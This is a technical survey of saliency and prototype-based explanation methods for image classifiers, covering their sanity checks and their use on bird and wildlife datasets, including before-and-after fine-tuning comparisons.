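Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, traced single responses with a deconvolutional network, which runs the layers of an ordinary network in reverse. They first ran a photograph through the network. Pooling layers pass on only the highest value from each small area, so they recorded where each of those values had been. They then kept one activation in the layer of interest, set all the others to zero and worked back towards the pixels. At each layer, the program does the following:

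1. It undoes the pooling by putting each value back in its recorded position, with zeros around it.
2. It replaces negative values with zero.
3. It applies the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally.

Suppose four neighbouring values are 1, 5, 0 and 2. Pooling passes on only the 5. On the way back, the program puts the signal where the 5 was and zeros in the other three places. The photograph determines these positions, so they account for some of the finished picture's resemblance to the bird.

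Zeiler and Fergus traced the nine strongest activations of each channel they showed back to the photographs, using a network trained on ImageNet. Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, layer 3 to textures such as mesh, layer 4 to parts such as dogs' faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects. Tracing can also correct a name given to a channel on the basis of its top photographs. For one channel in layer 5, the nine photographs seemed to have little in common, but the traced pictures showed that the channel responded to the grass in the background.

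The colours in such pictures need some care. In the figure that follows features through training, Zeiler and Fergus enhanced the colour contrast artificially.

Guided backpropagation is a later variant. It differs from deconvolution, and from the ordinary gradient, in how the signal passes back through a ReLU:

R(l) = R(l+1) × [R(l+1) > 0] × [f(l) > 0]

Here R(l+1) is the signal arriving from the layer above, and f(l) is the unit's response to the photograph. Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 if it doesn't. The ordinary gradient uses only the last bracket, and deconvolution uses only the first:

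| Unit's response | Signal from above | Ordinary gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation gives the cleanest pictures of the three methods, partly because it filters out so much of the signal. It discards negative signals at every ReLU, so evidence against a species tends to disappear from the picture. The second row shows this drawback with a heavy beak, which should count against an Indigo Bunting.

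### Covering parts of the photograph

Zeiler and Fergus also used a simpler test, called occlusion. They covered one part of the photograph after another with a grey square. Each time, they recorded the probability of the correct class and the total activation of the channel that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph.

In a photograph of a Pomeranian, the strongest channel responded to the dog's face. When the square covered the face, both the channel's activation and the probability of "Pomeranian" fell, and the network's answer became "tennis ball" if the dog's ball was still visible. In the other two examples, the strongest channel and the classifier relied on different parts of the photograph. The strongest channel for a car responded to the lettering on it, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In a picture of people with a dog, the strongest channel responded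 to the faces, while the classifier depended on the dog. These three photographs are only illustrations, but they refute the assumption that the decision always depends on the most active channel.

Occlusion measures the output directly, so it is better evidence than a traced response that the network uses a feature. It can still mislead. If a bird shows two blue wings, covering one leaves the other visible, and the score may hardly change even though the network depends on blue wings. The grey square also adds a flat patch with four straight edges. On a grey bird, it would remove the feather pattern but leave the colour almost unchanged.

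### Grad-CAM

The most widely used heat map in this kind of work is probably Grad-CAM. It combines the feature maps of a layer, usually the last convolutional one, into a single map for one class. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give the calculation in two steps:

α(k) = (1/Z) × Σ ∂S/∂A(k, i, j)

map(i, j) = max(0, Σ α(k) × A(k, i, j))

A(k, i, j) is the response of channel k in cell (i, j), S is the species score, and Z is the number of cells. The first line averages, over all cells, how fast the score rises as the channel's response rises. The second line adds up the feature maps, weighted by these averages, and replaces negative totals with zero.

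For example, a network might have only two channels, each with a 2 by 2 map. Channel 1 responds to blue and has a weight of 2 in the score for Indigo Bunting. Channel 2 responds to heavy beaks and has a weight of −1. The network averages each map before applying the weights, so raising one cell of channel 1 by 1 raises the average by 1/4 and the score by 0.5. Therefore α(1) = 0.5 and, by the same reasoning, α(2) = −0.25.

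| Cell | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Weighted sum | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 1 | 3 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 1 | −0.25 | 0 |

The two maps average 1.25 and 1, so the score, leaving aside the constant, is 2 × 1.25 − 1 × 1 = 1.5. The weighted sums also add up to 1.5. In a network that ends this way, as a standard ResNet does, Grad-CAM on the last layer therefore divides the score exactly among the cells, until its final step sets the cells that count against the species to zero. The top right cell, where the beak is evidence for a grosbeak, then looks the same as the empty cell below it.

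The program then enlarges the small map to the size of the bird photograph and overlays it in colour. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged map by the guided backpropagation picture, pixel by pixel, to add fine detail.

### How the choice of layer changes the map

The exact division holds only for the last layer. In earlier layers, the same channel can raise the score in one place and lower it in another, and averaging the gradient hides this. Suppose an early channel that responds to blue raises the bunting's score where it detects the wing and lowers it by the same amount where it detects an equally large patch of sky. The average gradient is 0, so the channel does not appear in the heat map, although the score depends on it in both places.

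Maps from earlier layers look more precise because their grids are finer, but they can highlight different places from those of later layers, as in the orangutan-nest network described above. An author who prints only the layer whose map highlights the wing has chosen the result, just as with channels picked by eye. It is better to choose the layer before seeing any maps, or to print the maps for every layer.

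### Small cells with a wide view

Each cell of a 7 by 7 heat map laid over a 224 by 224 pixel photograph covers a square 32 pixels wide, but the cell's response depends on a wider area, called its receptive field.

The architecture determines the size of the receptive field. In VGG-16, each 3 by 3 filter widens it by two steps of the current grid. Each pooling layer widens it by one step and then doubles the step size.

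| After pooling layer | Distance between cells, in pixels | Width of receptive field, in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 44 |
| 4 | 16 | 100 |
| 5 | 32 | 212 |

A cell in the middle of the last map can therefore draw on an area 212 pixels wide, about 44 times the area of the square it colours. Pixels near the centre of that area usually affect the cell more, because more paths connect them to it. But part of the value of a bright cell on the wing could still come from the head, or from the branch the bird is sitting on.

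Some networks avoid the problem by design. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* uses BagNet-33, whose cells lie 8 pixels apart and each respond to a patch only 33 pixels across. A peak on the wing therefore has to come from the wing or its immediate surroundings, but no cell can cover a whole bird. The paper tests locations more strictly than most. It takes two attributes with the same description but different body parts and checks whether the peak response for one lies nearer to its own part than to the other.

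### Parts that look like other parts

Unlike a heat map alone, ProtoPNet also shows what a part of the photograph resembles. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) trained it on the CUB dataset to identify a bird's species by comparing the bird with prototypes, which are patches from training photographs. Each of the 200 species has ten prototypes. For a red-bellied woodpecker, the network matches the bird's head to the head of another red-bellied woodpecker with a similarity score of 6.499, and its wing to another wing with a score of 4.392.

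The network first turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each with a list of numbers. It compares every cell with every prototype by the formula

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where d is the distance between the two lists and ε is a very small number. If ε is 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 0.01 scores 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7. The network keeps the highest similarity for each prototype and computes a weighted sum for each species. During training, the program also replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, which is why the prototype has a picture. On cropped photographs, ProtoPNet's accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of the same base network without prototypes.

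Chen and colleagues contrast this with explanations added to a finished network, because ProtoPNet computes its decision from the similarities. The decision does come from those numbers, but the picture of the matching part takes an extra step. The program enlarges the 7 by 7 map of similarities and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of its pixels. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the box therefore covers at least about 2,500 pixels, the area of a square 50 pixels wide, regardless of how much of the photograph affected the matching cell.

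### Testing whether the box contains the evidence

In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) examined this step in ProtoPNet and a related network, ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. They point out that a single similarity score may depend on the whole photograph, and that ProtoPNet's code calculates the receptive field but never uses it. In one of their examples, ProtoTree seems to compare tree branches, but the bird also contributes to the match.

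Xu-Darme and colleagues then traced the similarities back to the pixels with other methods, including one that averages gradients over noisy copies of the photograph. To compare the methods, they deleted the pixels that each ranked highest, up to 2% of the photograph, and measured how far the similarity fell. The traced patches were more faithful than the original boxes, which had often given the false impression that the network depended on the background. The researchers warn that imprecise boxes can also hide a real shortcut cue.

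Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured how much the pixels outside the box can matter. For every test photograph in CUB, they took the prototype with the strongest match and drew a box around the top 10% of its map. They then searched for small changes to the pixels outside the box that would weaken the match, and left the inside untouched. If the box contained all the evidence, nothing would happen. They tested ProtoPNet and three relatives:

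| Network | Fall in the match (%) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7 | 76.4 | 68.2 |
| ProtoPool | 11.2 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
| ProtoTree | 6.5 | 82.5 | 70.4 |
| TesNet | 3.4 | 81.6 | 75.8 |
| ProtoPNet, trained with random masks | 5.0 | 78.6 | 77.0 |

The search looks for the most damaging changes, so the table shows how much the surroundings can affect the model, not how much an ordinary background does. Sacha and colleagues trained the version in the last row on photographs with random rectangles greyed out or disturbed with noise, and it became both more accurate and less dependent on pixels outside the box. The match also fell less, by only 7.0%, when ProtoPNet was built on VGG-16 instead of the ResNet-34 used in the table. They attribute this to VGG's narrower receptive field.

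The problem is worse in vision transformers, because attention can bring information from anywhere in the photograph into any patch. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, tested five transformer classifiers that explain their decisions by parts, processing each part without the other patches. Accuracy on CUB fell by 33 percentage points for the two least affected classifiers, by 40 and 48 for transformer versions of ProtoPNet, and by 82 for ProtoViT, which left it close to guessing. Some of this loss could come from the classifiers never having seen isolated parts, but retraining their last layers on isolated parts recovered only some of it.

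A second test avoids that complication. Tomczyk and colleagues replaced a part with the photograph's mean colour and checked how much evidence each classifier still credited to it. The existing classifiers kept 75% to 95%, so a box on the wing can have nearly the same score when the wing is gone. Their own classifier, which encodes every part separately and adds explicit terms for pairs of parts, kept 3%.

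Even an accurately located prototype may represent more than one thing. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) found that prototypes in several prototype networks tend to cover more than one body part. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) describes a prototype that does not distinguish a bird's head from its wing, and splits it into two prototypes.

### Scrambling the weights

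A heat map can look right for reasons unrelated to learning. A map that merely outlines the most conspicuous object will fall on the bird in most photographs, as the summed feature maps of untrained networks do. To check for this directly, Adebayo and colleagues proposed scrambling the network's weights and drawing the map again. If the map barely changes, it cannot explain what the network has learned.

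"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested whether heat maps depend on a network's trained weights, using Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and some smaller networks. Starting at the output, it replaced the weights with random numbers, one block at a time, until no trained weights were left. One example was a photograph of a junco, a small songbird. The maps from the ordinary gradient and Grad-CAM changed as the weights were replaced. Those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, and still showed the bird crisply when all the weights were random.

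Maps made by multiplying the gradient by the pixel values still visibly showed the structure of the bird after several blocks were scrambled, because the photograph itself is a factor in the product. But their pattern of positive and negative values stopped resembling that of the original map almost as soon as the top layers were scrambled. Many figures hide this change because they show only the size of the values, not the sign.

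Adebayo and colleagues compare the maps that failed with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in a picture and needs no training. They explain why the two look alike for a very simple network, with one 3-by-3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active ReLUs. In a smooth area, the pattern of active ReLUs is the same around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge shows up in the map whatever the weights are.

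Another test used networks trained on randomly shuffled labels. They reached more than 95% accuracy on the training pictures, which is only possible by memorising the labels. A map that explains how pictures relate to labels should look very different for these networks than for one trained on the correct labels. For a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence.

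### Objections to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the result depends on the choice of pictures. An ImageNet photograph typically has one object in the middle. A trained network should respond to that object, and one with random weights may well do so too, so similar maps from the two networks could both be right.

To test whether guided backpropagation depends on a network's weights, researchers pasted together pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 to name only the object from one of two groups. In that pair, the espresso determined the label and the baboon was a distraction. In their examples, guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso in the fine-tuned network, but both objects in the pretrained network and in a random one, so the method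 can depend on the weights. This suggests that paired photographs could also be useful for testing bird networks, because a photograph of a single bird contains almost nothing else for a heat map to highlight. However, the evidence is a set of example pictures, and it does not show that guided backpropagation would distinguish between two features of the same bird.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the scoring. One common measure of similarity between two maps, SSIM, contains the factor

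(2 × cov(A, B) + C) / (var(A) + var(B) + C)

where A and B are matching patches of the two maps and C is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about 0. With variances of 1 and C = 0.01, the factor is about 0.005, which counts as an excellent result. A method that draws pure noise would therefore pass, and noisy methods such as the plain gradient have an unfair advantage.

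Binder and colleagues also question the order in which the layers are scrambled. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the lake affect the output, so a faithful map should leave it dark before and after the upper layers are scrambled. In a ResNet, skip connections carry activations past each block, and randomising a single layer can leave the class scores fairly similar, in which case the map should stay similar too. Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation did better than several gradient methods in an occlusion test, which measures whether the regions marked as important affect the output.

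These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change. They do less to justify a map that stays the same after every layer is scrambled, because the lower layers have then lost their training too. If the map for a photograph of a junco looks the same with no learned weights left, it may correctly show where the bird is, but it is no evidence that the network learned anything about juncos.

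Later papers mostly still use the randomisation test but rely on it less. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the test's shortcomings and uses it only as a complementary diagnostic. When it randomised the last three fully connected layers of a VGG-16, the maps from one method, SplitLRP, kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. Given the argument about lower layers, that figure alone should not rule out the method. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) randomised all the weights and compared maps for 100 ImageNet photographs. The regions selected before and after had an intersection over union of only 0.042. The result was less clear for a steering network in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026), where the rank correlation was still 0.56 after full randomisation. The paper attributes the remaining correlation to the geometry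 of the input.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the checks necessary but not sufficient, which seems right. For a fine-tuned bird network, they also omit the most interesting comparison, between the network before and after fine-tuning. Randomising the weights removes the effects of both pretraining and fine-tuning, so a heat map that changes could still depend entirely on what the network learned from ImageNet.

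### African wildlife and the palm behind the porcupine

Miao, Gaynor and colleagues (2019) applied these methods to camera-trap photographs in *Insights and approaches using deep learning to classify wildlife*. They trained a VGG-16 on 111,467 images of 20 species from Gorongosa National Park in Mozambique. The network identified 87.5% of the test images correctly. Accuracy by species ranged from 95.2% for civets to 54.3% for reedbuck, a medium-sized antelope.

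Miao and colleagues used Guided Grad-CAM on the last convolutional layer to see which features the network had picked out. The images highlighted the white stripes and spots of a nyala, an antelope, and the faces and tails of baboons. For impalas, they highlighted the black streaks on the rear and the line between the dark back and the white belly. They also highlighted black spots between the impalas' hind legs and belly. These spots were not among the descriptors people mostly used, and the researchers suggest them as a cue for future identification.

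Miao and colleagues then compared these features with the ones that people use. For nine randomly chosen images of each species, at least two of four team members had to agree on which features matched. They expressed the result as a Dice score, which is twice the number of shared features divided by the sum of the two feature counts. If the network's pictures show four features, people list five and three are shared, the score is 2 × 3 / (4 + 5) ≈ 0.67. The average across species was 0.69. They call the comparison relatively informal and conclude that the network uses features similar to human ones "to some extent".

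The choice of method weakens that conclusion, since Guided Grad-CAM is one of the two methods that failed the randomisation test. The broad location of the highlighted area probably does reflect the weights, because it comes from Grad-CAM. The detail within that area comes from guided backpropagation, which tends to highlight strong edges, such as those of white stripes on a dark antelope. People also describe animals by their conspicuous markings, so the pictures would probably match their descriptions to some extent even if the network had learned something else. Scoring pictures made from the same photographs by a network with random weights would show how much agreement occurs without any learning.

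The study's findings about bias come from a separate analysis of individual units, not from these heat maps. For each species, Miao and colleagues ranked the units in the last convolutional layer by mutual information, which measures how much a unit's response reveals about whether the image shows that species. They then cut out the nine 60-by-60-pixel patches that produced the strongest responses in each of the top five units. For porcupines, the most informative unit responded to palm plants, which appear in most of the training images of porcupines. The second responded to quills and the third to bodies with faces.

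One of the reedbuck units responded to nearly identical patches of background, because the same camera had taken many of the reedbuck images. The test accuracy could not reveal this, since Miao and colleagues had split the images at random and pictures from one camera could end up in both the training and test sets. They warn that such an association may well disappear with more cameras.

Mutual information measures association, so the palm unit is a strong candidate for a shortcut cue, but this doesn't prove that the network depends on it. Testing the network on photographs of porcupines without palms would settle the question. Checking the network's mistakes also revealed a problem with the labels. The network classified one image as "impala", which was the animal in the foreground, but the image was labelled "reedbuck" because a few dark specks in the distance were reedbuck.

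### Whether people can spot a wrong identification

One reason to show a heat map is to help someone notice when the network is wrong. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 950 online participants in 19 studies, each with 50 people and one kind of explanation. The studies used birds from CUB because few people can identify them, and hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

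In the first task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether it was right. In the second, they saw explanations for four possible species and had to pick the correct one, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The figures are percentages:

| Explanation | Believed when the network was right | Believed when it was wrong | Correct choice of four, network right | Correct choice of four, network wrong |
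|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 26.4 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 | 32.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 | Not reported |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 | Not reported |

People believed two thirds of the wrong predictions that came with a Grad-CAM map, almost the same share as for correct predictions. If half of the predictions had been wrong, their judgements would have been correct 52.6% of the time. In the second task, people with Grad-CAM maps did well when the network was right but no better than guessing when it was wrong. The maps seem to help people see which answer the network favours, which is of little use when that answer is wrong. When Kim and colleagues asked which species the network had predicted, people shown Grad-CAM maps answered correctly 69.2% of the time for correct predictions and 53.6% for wrong ones.

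Kim and colleagues found almost no relation between how well a Grad-CAM map located the object and how confident participants were in the prediction. For ProtoPNet, they also asked people to rate how similar the matched parts looked. These ratings did not agree significantly with the network's similarity scores, so two patches that the network scores as nearly the same may look quite different to a person.

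*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE's design, arguing that people are unreliable when they rate vague qualities on a fine scale, and that HIVE sorted the prototypes by species and hid their activation values, so participants did not follow the process the network uses. This criticism is fair for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, whose explanations Kim and colleagues had to simplify heavily, but it hardly affects the Grad-CAM results, which are the ones that matter for most papers on fine-tuned networks. However, the participants were not birdwatchers, and an expert who can see that the highlighted wing has the wrong bars might do better.

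### A bright wing and three possible reasons

A heat map that highlights a wing does not show whether the network responded to the wing's colour, texture or shape. This is true even if the map changes when someone scrambles the network's weights, the receptive field is small, and covering the wing lowers the species score.

The reason lies in the formula. Add a channel for barred feathers to the Grad-CAM example and give it the same weight as the channel for blue, so that α is 0.5 for both. These three wings then produce the same value in the top left cell:

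| Wing | Response to blue | Response to bars | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain blue | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Barred brown | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Faintly barred, pale blue | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Grad-CAM adds up the channels in each cell, so the sum doesn't show which ones contributed. Showing each channel's share separately would recover some of this information, but only if someone had already worked out what the channels respond to. Occlusion can't separate the channels' contributions either, because the square hides everything under it.

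ProtoPNet narrows down what the network might be responding to but doesn't identify it. Chen and colleagues show a prototype whose nearest matches are all yellow stripes on the wings of Golden-winged Warblers. The match could depend on the yellow, the contrast between the stripe and the surrounding grey, or the position of a pale band on a folded wing. Finding out which requires a photograph with only one of these changed, such as the same warbler with its stripes recoloured.

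## Comparing the network before and after fine-tuning

A photograph of a warbler with recoloured stripes could show that a fine-tuned network responds to yellow, but not whether it learned to do so during pretraining or fine-tuning. No picture of the fine-tuned network alone can show this, whether it is a feature map, a synthetic image or a heat map, because the final weights don't show which training produced them. Showing that the response came from fine-tuning requires a comparison with another network.

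### Species and photographs that ImageNet shares with CUB

Pretraining on ImageNet includes a good deal of bird identification. *Birds look like cars* (2025) notes that some ImageNet categories overlap with the species in CUB, and a list of categories in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) includes goldfinch, junco, jay and indigo bunting. Indigo buntings are blue, so if a figure shows a channel that responds to blue plumage, that channel could easily date from pretraining.

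Pretraining a network without the shared species would remove this doubt, but the labels don't reliably identify which photographs to leave out. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) checked ImageNet's 13,450 validation images of wild animals with the help of ecologists and found that 12% were mislabelled, with more than 90% mislabelled in some categories.

The two datasets also share some photographs, so Caltech advises caution with pretrained networks, but the overlap is tiny. *Spatial Transformer Networks* (2015) reports that 22 of the 5,794 test photographs are shared, and guopei, in *Overlap Between ImageNet and CUB*, found 23 by comparing the files' checksums. If a network with an accuracy of 84% named all 22 correctly, leaving them out would lower its accuracy by only about 0.06 percentage points. For a claim that a network acquired something during fine-tuning, the shared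 species are a much bigger problem than the shared photographs. Neither count covers networks such as CLIP, which were pretrained on other images from the internet.

### Which networks to compare

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020), Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang compared four networks: a pretrained network, a fine-tuned network, a network with random weights, and a network trained on the new task from random weights. A frozen network with a new classifier can serve as a fifth comparison.

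For pictures, the pretrained network is the most useful. Fine-tuning starts from its weights, so channel 200 of a layer is the same channel before and after, and a researcher can draw it twice. Both versions need the same photographs, and these should include more than birds. Suppose a channel gives these responses:

| Photograph | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Blue bird | 4.0 | 4.2 |
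| Blue car | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| Grey bird | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The channel's response to blue came from pretraining. During fine-tuning it stopped responding to cars, which makes "blue plumage" a better name for it than before. A figure of the fine-tuned channel with photographs from CUB would show only blue birds, and a reader would conclude that the network had learned blue plumage from fine-tuning.

The frozen network shows how well the old features already work for the new task. The network trained from scratch shows whether training on the bird photographs alone can produce a given feature. Its channels don't line up by position with those of the fine-tuned network, because the features end up in a different order, so a researcher can only search it for a similar feature.

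Two studies report accuracy for all three kinds of training. Ge, McCool and colleagues, in *Subset Feature Learning for Fine-Grained Category Classification*, used an early eight-layer network on CUB photographs cropped to the bird. Gonthier, Gousseau and Ladjal (2020), in *An analysis of the transfer learning of convolutional neural networks*, trained an Inception-V1 to sort paintings into 25 styles. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

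| Network | Bird species | Painting styles |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen ImageNet features, new classifier | 58.0 | 31.0 |
| Trained from scratch | 11.4 | 45.3 |
| Fine-tuned from ImageNet weights | 68.3 | 55.2 |

On birds, the frozen features accounted for most of the accuracy, and fine-tuning added about 10 points, compared with 24 on paintings. This fits the idea that much of a bird network's ability comes from ImageNet, though accuracy doesn't show which features the network uses, and the extra 10 points could in principle come from plumage colour. The gain also varies with the task. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) found that fine-tuning usually beat the two alternatives, but only by a little on some datasets.

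With a score of 11.4%, this network could learn little from CUB's roughly 6,000 training photographs alone. The ResNet-50 that Cao and Wu trained from scratch on the same species reached 58.6%, so 11.4% is not a fixed limit.

### Thirty thousand synthetic images of faces, flowers and pets

Szabó, Katona and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing Transfer Learning*, made before-and-after pictures of a whole network. They started with an Inception-V1 that had ImageNet weights and fine-tuned it separately on three datasets:

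| Dataset | Size | Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | More than 200,000 photographs of faces | 40 yes-or-no attributes | 0.90 |
| Flowers17 | 1,360 photographs | 17 kinds of flower | 0.99 |
| Animals | 6,200 photographs | 31 breeds of dog and cat | 0.94 |

They let every layer change and trained for 200 passes through the data. Then they computed a synthetic image for each of the network's 7,280 channels, once with the ImageNet weights and once with each of the three new sets, for a total of about 30,000 images.

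To see when the changes happen, Szabó and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on faces with only 10 photographs per step and visualised the channels at several points between the start and step 3,000. Several characteristic face features appeared after only 100 to 600 photographs. ImageNet also contains human faces, but at a very different scale, and the higher-layer pictures from before fine-tuning rarely showed similar patterns. Szabó and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the network learned the face features during fine-tuning and did not already have them in latent form.

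A figure of the fine-tuned network alone could not support the same conclusion, so this is the right comparison to make, but it leaves another explanation open. A synthetic image shows only what excites a channel most. If a pretrained channel responded most strongly to clock dials, for example, and slightly less to faces, a small change in its weights could make it respond most strongly to faces, and the picture would change completely. This explanation would also fit the speed of the change. Measuring how strongly the pretrained channels respond to CelebA photographs would help to decide between the two explanations.

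Some face detectors clearly developed from detectors in the original network. ImageNet has many animal faces at about the right size, and fine-tuning often adjusted the detectors for parts of those faces only subtly. The patterns in the synthetic images repeat every 4 to 120 pixels or so, depending on the channel, and this distance also tended to stay the same during fine-tuning.

With the two small datasets, the higher layers became repetitive, and the pictures of two channels were often indistinguishable. Szabó and colleagues concede that the search for the images could in principle cause this repetition, but they think it is too common and consistent for that explanation. CUB's training set is almost exactly the same size as Animals, so a bird network might have the same redundancy, although telling 200 species apart requires more variety than telling 31 breeds apart. If it does, a figure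 with five channels that all seem to detect blue plumage is hardly better evidence than a figure with one.

Szabó and colleagues write that the main risk of their method is that "the human brain is prone to making up stories where information is ambiguous". They also acknowledge that there is a thin line between highlighting and cherry-picking, and ask readers to check the claims against the full collection online. One of their figures shows the first four channels of every seventh layer, regardless of how they look. They ran no quantitative tests and left those for later work.

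A second set of pictures, for a few channels near the top of the face network, came from searching only among the images that a face generator can produce. These pictures look like photographs of people, and often share unusual features with the ordinary synthetic images of the same channel. But some properties that appeared repeatedly across runs, such as the person's gender, came from the search and not from the channel. So repeating a search is not enough to show that a colour in the picture belongs to the channel.

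### What a change of preferred colour means for plumage

The finding that matters most for plumage is that Szabó and colleagues saw few changes in the lowest layers apart from colour. A channel there kept its pattern, such as stripes in a certain direction, but its synthetic image changed colour. The patterns themselves changed only further up the network, subtly at first.

Fine-tuning can change the colours that a channel responds to, and a bird network may well acquire new colour preferences. But these changes occur in layers whose channels respond to small areas and simple patterns. A channel there that switches from green stripes to blue ones will respond to blue stripes on a wing or a deckchair, because it cannot detect plumage as such. Evidence that the network learned plumage colour would have to come from a change in a layer whose channels can distinguish feathers from other blue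 things, but the pictures of those layers mix colour with shape and texture.

The new colours may also have little to do with the labels. Skin tones are common in the CelebA photographs, and several of the dataset's 40 attributes are hair colours. The channels could have adapted to either, and the visualisations do not show which. For birds, one could fine-tune a second network on the same photographs with shuffled species labels. If its early channels shift towards the same blues and browns, the shift comes from the general colours of the photographs.

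A synthetic image can also exaggerate a change in how a channel responds to colour. Suppose a channel responds to blue stripes at 1.00 and to orange stripes at 0.99, and fine-tuning swaps the two values. If the search finds the maximum each time, the picture turns from blue to orange, although the channel's responses have changed by only about 1%. Comparing the channel's responses to plain striped patches in a range of colours, before and after fine-tuning, would show how much it has changed.

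### The same experiment on paintings

Gonthier and colleagues used the same kind of network and the same method for their synthetic images, but added a measurement. For each channel, they found the 100 training paintings with the strongest responses, once before fine-tuning and once after, and calculated

overlap(k) = |T_before(k) ∩ T_after(k)| / 100

where T(k) is the set of top paintings for channel k. With about 70,000 training paintings, two random sets of 100 would share 0.14 paintings on average, so even an overlap of 5% means that a good part of the old response has survived.

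The lowest layers hardly changed, in colour or otherwise. This differs from what Szabó and colleagues saw. One possible reason is that the main runs on paintings lasted at most 20 passes through the data, compared with 200 in their study. Another is that paintings have much the same range of colours as ordinary photographs. Gonthier and colleagues favour the second kind of explanation. They mention an earlier network whose low-level filters did change when researchers fine-tuned it on almost monochrome drawings.

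The middle layers changed more visibly. One channel's synthetic image had looked like a flower before fine-tuning and showed the triangular gable of a house afterwards. Another channel came to detect red and blue drapery, and its top paintings after fine-tuning include many figures in blue dresses, such as the Virgin Mary. A third, with an overlap of 46%, seemed to detect arches both before and after fine-tuning, and to respond more strongly to bigger arches afterwards. On average, the overlap fell steadily from the lowest layers to the highest, and channels with a low overlap tended to be those whose synthetic images had changed most.

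The drapery channel closely resembles a plumage channel, since both combine a colour with a kind of surface. The comparison is good evidence that fine-tuning changed the drapery channel, because the same channel in the pretrained network produced a different visualisation and responded most strongly to different images. It doesn't show whether the channel depends on the blue, the folds or the presence of a robed figure.

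The result also depended on the training set. When Gonthier and colleagues fine-tuned the ImageNet network directly on IconArt, a set of 5,955 paintings with labels such as "angel", the same channel did not become a detector of blue drapery. It did when they trained on the 80,000 paintings first and then on IconArt. CUB's training set is about as small as IconArt, so a colour detector in a network fine-tuned only on CUB may have existed before fine-tuning. Looking at the same channel with its ImageNet weights would help check this.

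What a channel learns during fine-tuning also depends partly on chance. Gonthier and colleagues trained the network twice with each of five settings, always from the same ImageNet weights, and followed one channel. It came to respond to buildings in one run, to both buildings and colourful flowers in others, and only to black-and-white images in another. Even two runs with identical settings could produce very different detectors. A single before-and-after pair therefore shows that a channel changed in that run, but not that training on those images leads to that feature.

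In the highest layers, the synthetic images were hard to interpret, but the paintings that activated a channel most strongly often came from one style or a few related ones. One channel responded mostly to Japanese woodblock prints, although its synthetic image did not show this. A channel in a high layer of a bird network could similarly become specific to the Indigo Bunting.

Networks trained from scratch gave less readable pictures above the lowest layers, even where a channel clearly responded to one style. When Gonthier and colleagues kept the low ImageNet layers fixed and started all the others from random weights, readable detectors for drapery and checkerboards appeared again. Training on paintings was evidently enough to build a drapery detector from simple ImageNet features, without an existing one to adapt.

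### Measuring how far a layer has moved

Pictures cover one channel at a time, and a reader has to judge by eye how much they differ. Several measures compare whole layers instead. The most common is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which in its simplest form is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y contain the two layers' activations for the same photographs, with one row per photograph, one column per channel, and each channel's average subtracted. The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the two sets of activations are the same apart from a rotation and overall scale, and 0 if no channel in one is correlated with any channel in the other.

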